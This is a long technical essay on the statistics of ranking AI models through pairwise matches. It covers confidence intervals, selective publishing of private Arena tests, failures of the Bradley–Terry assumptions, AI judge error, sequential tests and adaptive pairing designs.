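|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
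| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 after adjustment, −173.1 in chips | see left |

The interval for GPT-4's adjusted result is ±25.6. All intervals here are 1.96 times the standard deviations in the detailed results. The summary table by Provost and colleagues uses one standard deviation for the GPT-5 models but 1.96 for most of the others, which makes the GPT-5 results look more precise than they are.

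GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from a poker program far stronger than they were. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. To remove luck from that result, the first step is to average over the cards the program could have held, which lowers it to 5.5. Subtracting a further 9.6 for favourable cards and 13.8 for favourable random choices by the program leaves −17.8. GPT-5.3 with extra high reasoning ranked first after these adjustments but would have ranked sixth by chips won.

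Provost and colleagues estimate that AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Even so, 5,000 hands are too few to settle the order at the top. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 ± 9.4 bb/100, both with extra high reasoning, and leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.2 ± 11.7. Neither lead is significant, but its lead of 14.8 ± 7.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro is.

If the true gap between the two GPT models is 1.8 bb/100, detecting it with 90% power would take about 373,000 hands per model. The 5,000 hands cost $1,041 for GPT-5.3 and $1,915 for GPT-5.4, so the longer test would cost about $220,000. Without AIVAT, it would cost roughly ten times as much.

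Lower in the ranking, the results do not show that Grok 4 plays better than a program that folds whenever it can. Provost and colleagues rank each player by the lower end of its confidence interval, which puts the folding program above Grok 4 because the program's results vary less.

A model's loss to GTO Wizard AI also does not predict its results against other models. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark misses such weaknesses, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge.

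### Mathematical duels

Rank ranges can also be wide for reasons other than card luck. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models each write 30 mathematics problems and try to solve the other models' problems. A check removed 11 faulty problems, and the models made 10,062 attempts to solve the remaining 559.

Xu and colleagues treat each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty. A model's final rating is the average of its ability as a solver and the mean difficulty of the problems it wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems.

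Xu and colleagues compared each model's confidence interval with all the others, much as Arena does, to find the range of ranks the model could hold. The best and worst possible ranks were 5.05 places apart on average, so a typical model could hold about six different ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro could rank 1st or 2nd, GPT-5.4 could rank 1st to 3rd, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could rank anywhere from 4th to 12th.

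Many of the ten thousand attempts by the 19 models carried little information. About 39% of the problems were solved by every solver, so they did not help rank the solvers. A model that solves 95% of about 530 problems has a solver rating with a 95% interval of roughly ±68 points, compared with ±30 if it solved half of them. The solver rating makes up half of the final rating, and the other half depends on only 30 problems per author.

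The final ratings have an average interval of about ±56 points, while neighbouring models are 37 points apart on average. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between two models is about ±79 points, or roughly two places in the ranking. With 120 problems per author instead of 30, that margin would shrink to about ±40 points, close to the average gap between neighbours.

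## Errors that more matches do not remove

A confidence interval accounts for chance error in a model's match results. It assumes that nobody picked the result because it was high, that one number describes each model's strength, and that the prompts, voters and judges stay the same. If one of these assumptions fails, more matches can produce a narrower interval around the wrong value.

### Publishing the best of several scores

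Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true strength plus a chance error, so the highest score is usually too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 scores is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average, and the best of 27 by 2.0.

| Versions tested | Average excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
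|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The figures in points assume well-matched opponents and no ties.

The published interval does not account for this selection of the best version. An ordinary 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value. For the best of 27 equally strong versions, the chance is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

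If the versions differ in strength, choosing the highest score also tends to select a better model. Let σ be the standard error of each score and τ the standard deviation of the true strengths. Luck then accounts for a share of

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the winner's expected lead over the average version. With σ = 11 points and τ = 20, the best of ten scores is on average 35 points above the average version. About 27 of those points are real and 8 are luck.

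A leaderboard makes the same kind of selection even if every developer publishes everything. If ten models are equally strong and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the model in first place is overrated by almost 8 points on average. The effect is smaller when the models differ more, because a model that is far ahead can finish first without luck, but a model at the top is still more likely to be overrated than underrated.

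New votes reduce this bias only if they arrive after the selection. If a version collected 1,000 votes in testing and 1,000 after release, and the platform counts them all, half of the original excess remains. Counting only the later votes would remove the excess immediately.

### Private tests on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could select scores in this way. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They examined about 2 million matches and identified unreleased models in a sample of matches from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 such models on the main text arena leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of unreleased models.

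To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the conclusions. It quoted slightly different scores for the identical copies, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of 18 to 22 points, and correctly noted that such a difference is within the expected noise. The intervals that Singh and colleagues published give a difference of 17 ± 30 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

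The experiment therefore does not show that Arena treated the copies differently. But a developer can exploit chance differences by publishing the better of two scores. With intervals this wide, doing so with two identical copies gains the developer about 6 points on average. The two versions of the 32B model differ by 38 ± 34 points, so at least part of that difference is probably real.

LMArena also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and LMArena said the researchers had chosen its spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Even the smaller gain requires scores with a standard deviation of 27 points, more than twice the chance error after 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come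 from real differences between the versions.

LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. The table above gives 14 points without ties, or about 12 if a quarter to a third of the votes are ties, so the estimate is plausible. LMArena also argued that any larger gain must reflect a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

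This answers the statistical objection better than the objection about fairness. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with slightly weaker models on average ranked above a competitor because it could test several and publish the best. The chosen model may really be better, but the competitor did not have the same choice. LMArena replied that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues maintain that only some developers knew about the option.

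### Unequal data, retired models and the current rules

The other main findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion* concern fairness. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data through its models' matches, and Google received 19.2%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

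LMArena also objected that open models had 40.9% of the matches, not the 8.8% given in the paper. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and models that have downloadable weights but are less open at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

More matches also give a model's developer more examples of the prompts that Arena's users write, and some of those prompts recur. For example, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

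Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training three copies of a small model, varying the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using an AI judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with a 70% share. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly.

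LMArena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge does not represent live human votes. Each win rate has a standard error of only about 2 percentage points, so the gain is far too large to be chance. The test shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it does not measure how many rating points a company would gain on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena had dropped 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. In their NeurIPS 2025 presentation, the researchers stood by their findings on private testing, data access and retired models.

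Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025 it began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if it had tested the model anonymously before release. Arena says the mark stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. It had originally proposed a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, and only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies the mark to every model tested this way but does not specify how many votes are needed.

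As of late October 2026, Arena's policy still allows developers to test several private versions, and Arena reports those results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena did adopt their suggestion to publish a list of retired models. It also does not let developers stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

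Another rule is meant to ensure that the tested model is the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). A developer whose model joins the leaderboard before its public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

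### Odds between related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* found, in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, that the Bradley–Terry assumption of one strength per model fails systematically for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

A possible reason is that related models write similar answers. When two answers differ in style, tone and content, a voter's taste can easily outweigh a difference in quality. When they are nearly the same, taste matters less, and the better answer wins more often. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* measures this with a multiplier c on the difference in strength:

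log-odds of a win = c × (strength of A − strength of B),

where strengths are on a logarithmic scale and c is 1 for unrelated models. For two versions of the same model, c is 1.37. It is 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win probability of 70% into 76%.

These values exclude ties, which are more common between related models. Counting ties as half a win, as Arena does, lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 points in the same direction, though less clearly.

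In a test on votes the researchers had set aside, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to zero, so a prediction of 60% should have been about 61%. The error is small, but it affects comparisons between a new version of a model and the one it replaces, which developers care about.

The researchers used their estimated multipliers to simulate that comparison in two ways. In the first, the new version played only unrelated models, and a standard Bradley–Terry rating predicted its probability of beating the old version. In the second, the two versions played each other.

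| Decisive votes on the new version | Typical error, votes against other models | Typical error, direct votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 percentage points | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes were enough to bring the typical error down to 3 points. With votes against other models, the error never fell below about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were. For closely matched models, a 2.5-point error is equivalent to about 17 Elo points.

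Correcting for related pairs hardly changes the overall ranking, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction moved the average model by 2.2 Elo points and no model by more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The leaderboard can therefore correctly show that a new version is better but still understate how often it wins.

### Cycles

One strength per model also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A cycle can arise even if every voter judges consistently. Suppose a third of the prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics, and the models rank as follows:

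| Prompt | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on coding and mathematics, B beats model C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics. If the three subjects come up equally often, each model wins two-thirds of its matches against one rival and loses two-thirds against the other. If all pairs also meet equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the three models the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would make the equal ratings more precise, but the prediction for each pair would still be wrong by 17 percentage points.

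The fit can also rank two models in the wrong order when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair plays the same number of matches, B wins more matches in total than A because it beats C so often, and the fit rates B about 20 Elo points above A.

Some apparent cycles arise only by chance. If three models are equally strong, each pair's majority is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations form a cycle. A quarter of such trios will therefore look cyclic, however many matches they play. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that when models are evenly spaced in strength and every pair meets once, chance cycles occur almost only among models close in strength. The share of all trios that form chance cycles is then roughly inversely proportional to the square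 of the number of models.

Failing to find a cycle is also weak evidence that there is none, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. The usual tests assume that the models have a consistent order and look for violations, which a small sample can easily miss. Toyoda's test instead assumes that the order is inconsistent until the results rule out a cycle for each trio of models. If A wins 55% of its matches against B and C, and B wins 55% against C, passing the test at the 5% level takes about 420 matches per pair.

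Xing looked for cyclic patterns in the 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues also analysed. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes covering 32 models and 74 pairs. Even the best-fitting set of strengths left 4.2% of the variation in the pairs' log-odds unexplained. In data simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, chance alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and the share reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of simulations.

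The excess is therefore probably real, but it is small. Any mismatch in the size of the odds contributes to it, including the lopsided results between related models, so it is not a count of actual cycles. Xing suggests that voters pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but acknowledges that the votes do not establish the cause.

Cycles may affect particular pairs of models, but there is little evidence that they distort the leaderboard as a whole. In older Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other model selected for *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), although the full set of results did not fit a single order. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside ordinary apps, found its own data less cyclic than Arena's. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than a standard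 fit.

### Changing prompts and voters

A rating also depends on what people ask. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 and then fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

Such changes can reverse the order of two models even if neither has changed. Suppose A beats B on 55% of English prompts but only 40% of others. With the language mix of April 2023, A wins 51.4% of matches and leads by about 10 Elo points. With the mix of January 2025, it wins 48.5% and trails by about 11. A fit to the whole period would give a precise average of these results, but that average may not reflect what users ask today.

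Retired models make the problem worse because all the votes on them come from an earlier mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose win probabilities depended on the type of task. One type dominated the first 1,000 matches and another the next 1,000. When one model retired after the first phase, the final ranking was different from when all four kept playing. The retirement also affected the remaining models, because their old results against the retired model still counted towards their ratings.

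Arena's rules can also change the mix of prompts and votes. Since May 2026, the leaderboard has included votes from ordinary chats that Arena converted into battles. These prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding. In these battles, Arena counts only votes that favor one of the two answers, so the share of ties changes too. Arena said the extra votes would narrow the confidence intervals and warned that scores might shift slightly.

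When Arena collected votes for its video leaderboards on the chat platform Discord, people could vote on videos made from someone else's prompt. By March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

Restricting a score to recent votes avoids mixing old and new conditions, but leaves fewer votes. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

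### Automated judges

An AI judge has its own preferences, and its verdict can depend on how the instructions are worded. If the same judge with the same instructions decides every match, these preferences affect the whole ranking.

In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three AI judges scored each of 4,676 Arena matches under five differently worded sets of instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value and checked how often the 95% interval from a single combination contained it. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time.

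The intervals became less reliable because they narrowed around the result that one judge would give after infinitely many matches. If that result differs from the true value by a typical amount b, the full variance of the error is

s²/n + b²,

where s is the standard deviation of a single match result and n is the number of matches. The ordinary interval includes only s²/n. For near-even win rates, a b of about 1.4 percentage points would be enough to reduce coverage to 78% at 2,000 matches. At 10,000 matches, coverage would fall to about half.

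Messing's method adds the variation between judges and wordings to the interval, which kept coverage at 95% or above. But it measures only whether the judges agree with one another, so it would miss a bias that all three could share. Human votes provide a separate check. Averaging the judges' scores raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% of the matches in which both named a winner.

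A fixed judge error also increases how much developers can gain by publishing the best of several results. Messing estimated the average gain from 27 attempts with a median of 163 matches per model, then projected the gain for 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard.

| How matches are judged | Gain with 163 matches per model | Projected gain with 3,464 |
|---|---|---|
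| Human voters | 45 Elo points | 10 |
| One AI judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three AI judges, five wordings, averaged | 32 | 7 |

More than three-quarters of the advantage disappears as human votes accumulate, but most of it remains with a single AI judge, because extra matches do not average out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and wording.

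## Getting a reliable order from fewer matches

Chance error shrinks as matches accumulate, but a good design can reduce it as much with fewer matches. The earlier table of match counts for two models assumed that the tester fixes the number of matches in advance. Testers save matches by stopping once the evidence is clear and by choosing which models to pair.

### The sequential probability ratio test

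A sequential probability ratio test checks after every match whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. The tester starts with two hypotheses, for example that models A and B are equal and that A leads by 10 Elo points. A wins 50% of matches under the first and 51.44% under the second, so every win by A is slightly more probable under the second hypothesis and every loss slightly more probable under the first. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

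- a win adds ln(0.5144/0.5), or 0.0284;
- a loss adds ln(0.4856/0.5), or −0.0292.

The running total is the log-likelihood ratio. If α is the accepted chance of declaring a lead between equal models and β the accepted chance of missing a real 10-point lead, the test stops at

upper limit = ln((1−β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1−α)).

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, the standard values in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers. If A has won 2,580 of 5,000 matches, the total is 2.53, so play continues. If A then wins 60 of the next 100, the total reaches 3.07 and the tester accepts the 10-point lead. The test can also count draws. In Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a program that carries out the test, each draw adds the logarithm of the ratio between the two hypotheses' draw probabilities.

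| A's true lead | Chance of accepting the 10-point lead | Average number of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 6,400 |
| 5 points | 50% | 10,500 |
| 10 points | 95% | 6,400 |
| 20 points | over 99.9% | 2,400 |

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates takes about 13,100 matches. The sequential test takes half as many on average when either hypothesis is true. It saves the fewest matches when the true lead is halfway between the two hypothesized leads, and about a quarter of sequential tests then run longer than 13,100 matches.

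### How chess programmers use it

Developers of the chess engine Stockfish test changes on Fishtest, which uses a generalised version of the test. This version estimates unknown quantities, such as the draw rate, from the games themselves. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system also scores games in pairs. A pair has five possible results, from two losses to two wins, and a win plus a loss counts the same as two draws. If an opening strongly favours White and each version of the engine plays White once, the pair is tied and the opening adds no noise. Scoring in pairs saves a substantial number of games.

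Engine developers look for small gains. The forum thread *Getting SPRT right* gives an older example, a test of no gain against a gain of 6 points that produced 716 wins, 591 losses and 2,163 draws. From these 3,470 games, Fishtest's code calculated a log-likelihood ratio of 2.99, just past the upper limit, while another program calculated 4.37. The two programs probably defined a rating point differently, since 4.37 is correct on the ordinary Elo scale. Fishtest's 6 points were worth only about 3.7 ordinary Elo points. If a change really gains 3.7 points and 62% of games are draws, as they were here, the test takes about 18,000 games on average.

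That example finished early because the observed gain was about 12 points. But a test designed for tiny gains can take many games even when the gain is huge. In an experiment quoted in *sprt and margin of error*, the engine Komodo played a version of itself that searched one step less deeply, and the test's limits were suited to small improvements. The stronger version needed 273 games to pass, although its score of 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws implies a lead of about 160 points. The test is slow because each win adds little to the total when both hypotheses predict nearly even games. With the 10-point test above, even a model that never loses needs 104 wins to pass.

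### Why repeated checks produce false leads

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only for a single check at a time fixed beforehand, and each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. The table shows how often two equal models appear significantly different in at least one of several evenly spaced checks.

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
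| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of matches, a false lead is certain to appear eventually.

The sequential test avoids this problem because its limit accounts for repeated checking. If the models are equal, the likelihood ratio averages 1 after any number of matches. The upper limit of 2.94 is the logarithm of a ratio of 19. Since the ratio is never negative and averages 1, at most one in 19 contests between equal models can reach that limit, however often the tester checks.

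The drawback is that the sequential test sometimes continues when an ordinary confidence interval already excludes zero. In *SPRT LLR question*, brtzsnr posted a chess test that showed a gain of 6.2 ± 5.0 Elo points after 14,573 games. The test was still undecided because the log-likelihood ratio for 6 points against 0 was 2.99, below the limit of 3.34. The limit was that high because the tester had allowed only a 3% chance of a false gain.

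The same problem affects announcements about new models. Suppose a new model is exactly as strong as an established rival whose score is already precise, and the new model's developer checks the leaderboard after every 250 votes up to 5,000. In about one case in eight, the new model will have a "significant" lead at some check, which the developer could announce. A false lead at 1,000 votes must be at least 21.5 points, the half-width of the interval. By 5,000 votes, a lead of that size shrinks to about 4 points on average, since the later votes favour neither model.

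A platform can prevent this by announcing ranks only at a vote count chosen in advance. If it wants to check 20 times, it can keep the total chance of a false lead at 5% by requiring a lead of about 2.67 standard errors at each check, instead of 1.96. Neither rule corrects for comparing the new model with many rivals at once.

### Choosing which models meet

Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to decide which models should meet next. Chiang and colleagues chose each pair on Arena with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate:

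√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v measures how much its results vary. With equal v, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400.

They tested the rule on simulated votes based on 213,576 real ones. To estimate the win rates of all pairs to a chosen precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and adaptive pairing needed 4,400, or 35% fewer. For the models' scores, which determine the ranking, random pairing needed 17,200 votes and adaptive pairing needed 16,400, only 5% fewer. The smaller reduction makes sense because a Bradley–Terry fit already uses results against other opponents to fill in for pairs that rarely meet.

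Later methods choose pairs by how much information a match would add about the scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, use Fisher information, which favours matches between equally strong models. One version of their method minimises the average variance of the scores, and another reduces the joint uncertainty of all the scores. They report that their method outperforms existing ones on simulated and real data. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses adaptive sampling for a different goal, finding the models that no rival beats on every objective.

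The savings can be much larger when the goal is only to find the leader. Suppose 36 of 40 models trail the best one by at least 100 points. Giving every model 10,000 votes takes 200,000 votes in total, since each vote compares two models. A first round with 1,000 votes per model takes only 20,000 and leaves a standard error of about 16 points on each difference, which is enough to drop models that are 100 points behind. Giving the four remaining models 9,000 more votes each takes another 18,000. Their scores are then as precise as if every model had received 10,000 votes, for less than a fifth of the total.

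Adaptive pairing also works well for placing a new model in an established ranking. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the new model meets opponents near its current estimated strength, which narrows down its position like a search through a sorted list. It needs about log₂(M) opponents on a board of M models, or six instead of 39 when M is 40. *Decentralized Arena* places new models in two steps, first roughly and then more precisely. But meeting fewer opponents doesn't reduce the number of matches needed against each close rival, and an unlucky early result can send the search to the wrong part of the list.

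*DR-Arena* (2026) guards against such early luck by playing an extra round. It ranks six AI research agents with a Swiss system, which pairs agents with similar records. Three rounds are the recommended minimum for six entrants, but the organisers used four after a random start. Four rounds of three matches cover 12 of the 15 possible pairs, so with six entrants the system saves just three matches over playing every pair. With 64 entrants, six rounds would cover only 192 of 2,016 pairs.

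Separating two nearly equal models takes many matches, however the pairs are chosen. Direct matches between the two are the most informative, and detecting a 2-point lead with 90% power takes about 317,000 of them. Testing the two models only against others takes four times as many matches. Adaptive pairing can avoid that increase, but it cannot reduce the number below what direct matches require. Without a cap, it may use most of the available matches on a pair whose order hardly matters. Lee's allocation theorem implies that choosing the prompts instead of the pairs does not avoid this limit either.

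### A small bracket for every prompt

A single knock-out is unreliable, but hundreds of them can produce a good ranking. *VARCO Arena* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) runs a separate knock-out for each prompt in a benchmark. All models answer the prompt, the software draws a random bracket, and an AI judge picks the better answer in each match until one model remains. One Bradley–Terry fit then combines the match results from all the brackets. Devriesere and colleagues call this format a repeated or serial knock-out and trace the idea to 1959.

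For 20 models and 500 prompts, the brackets take 9,500 comparisons, or 19 per prompt. Comparing every model with a fixed reference answer takes 10,000, and comparing every pair of models on every prompt would take 95,000.

Pooling works because chance in the draw and in individual matches varies from prompt to prompt, while the models' strengths stay the same. In a bracket of eight, a model 100 points better than its rivals wins the title only 26% of the time. Over 500 brackets, it would win about 131 titles on average, compared with 53 for each rival. The gap of 78 titles is six times its standard error, so the best model is almost certain to win the most titles. With a 20-point lead, the expected gap is only 13 titles, barely more than one standard error. Pooled brackets therefore need many matches to detect small leads, as any other design does.

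Son and colleagues compared their rankings of 20 models with Arena's, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| AI judge | Prompts | Pooled brackets | Fixed reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.933 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 0.552 | 0.592 |

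The brackets usually did slightly better, but they could not make up for a weak judge. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, they beat the reference method for every number of models and prompts tried. Those simulations are less convincing than the real runs, because the published formula multiplies the win probability by the judge's accuracy. With a 90% accurate judge, two equal models would each win 45% of their matches, leaving 10% unaccounted for.

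Neither experiment compares pooled brackets with an all-play-all of the same number of matches, but the Bradley–Terry model makes that comparison possible. If all models are equally strong, every pair meets equally often in random brackets, so the two designs are equally precise. If four models are instead spaced 100 points apart, the top two meet about 707 times in 1,000 brackets (3,000 matches) and the bottom two about 371 times. In an all-play-all of 3,000 matches, every pair meets 500 times. The brackets therefore provide about 22% more information about the gap between the top two and 18% less about the gap between the bottom two, so they suit a reader who cares mostly about the top models.

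This calculation assumes, as Son and colleagues do, that results don't depend on the prompt. But a weak model that reaches a final has probably written an unusually good answer to that prompt. Because the same answer competes in every round, the model does better in the final than its overall strength would suggest, so the pooled fit is likely to understate the leads between models.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses per-question brackets to score answers rather than rank models. The judge scores both answers in each match, and an answer's final score is the average over all its matches. An answer that loses its first match is scored only once, so weak answers have the noisiest scores.

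### A plan for eight models and 20,000 matches

Suppose a buyer wants to find the best of eight models and can run 20,000 matches, not counting ties. If a quarter of votes are ties, that takes about 26,700 votes. The buyer decides that a lead of less than 20 Elo points, which means a win probability below 52.9%, is too small to matter.

The pilot consists of 100 matches for each of the 28 pairs, 2,800 in all. The models take turns at going first, or at appearing on the left, and every pair gets the same mix of prompts. Suppose the Bradley–Terry fit gives these ratings:

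| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1215 | 1205 | 1190 | 1100 | 1095 | 1005 | 990 | 970 |

The standard error of the difference between two models is about 19 points. To keep the chance of any false separation among the 28 pairs at 1%, the buyer requires a gap of 3.57 standard errors, or 68 points. C is 90 points ahead of D, and E is 90 points ahead of F, so the pilot establishes three groups: A, B and C at the top, D and E in the middle, and F, G and H at the bottom.

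The remaining 17,200 matches go to the three pairs in the top group, with a cap of 5,700 per pair. Only these new matches count towards the order within the group, because the pilot results determined which models are in it.

For each pair, the buyer runs two sequential tests on the same matches. One compares a 20-point lead for the first model with no lead, and the other does the same for the second model. The six tests share a 4% chance of a false lead, or 0.67% each, and each has a 10% chance of missing a true 20-point lead. The limits are therefore +4.9 and −2.3. The rules for stopping are:

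1. If either test reaches its upper limit, the buyer declares that model stronger.
2. If both tests reach their lower limits, the buyer treats the models as practically tied.
3. If the pair reaches 5,700 matches first, its order stays unresolved.

Testing a pair takes about 2,500 matches on average if the true lead is 20 points, 2,200 if the models are equal and 3,400 if the lead is 10 points. The whole plan would typically use between 9,000 and 13,000 matches, including the pilot. Giving every pair 90% power to detect a 20-point lead, with a correction for 28 comparisons, would take about 41,000 matches in an all-play-all and 164,000 in separate direct tests. The plan needs fewer matches partly because it does not determine the order within the lower groups.

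Suppose the tests show that A is stronger than C and that A and B are practically tied, while the test between B and C reaches the cap without a result. The buyer can then work out a range of possible ranks for each model by counting how many others have proved stronger and how many weaker, as Neuhof and Benjamini do.

| Model | Possible ranks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | Stronger than C, practically tied with B |
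| B | 1–3 | Practically tied with A, order with C unresolved |
| C | 2–3 | Weaker than A, order with B unresolved |
| D, E | 4–5 | Order unresolved |
| F, G, H | 6–8 | Order unresolved |

The chance that any declared ordering is wrong is at most about 5%, with 1% from the pilot and 4% from the later tests. The buyer can choose between A and B on price or speed.
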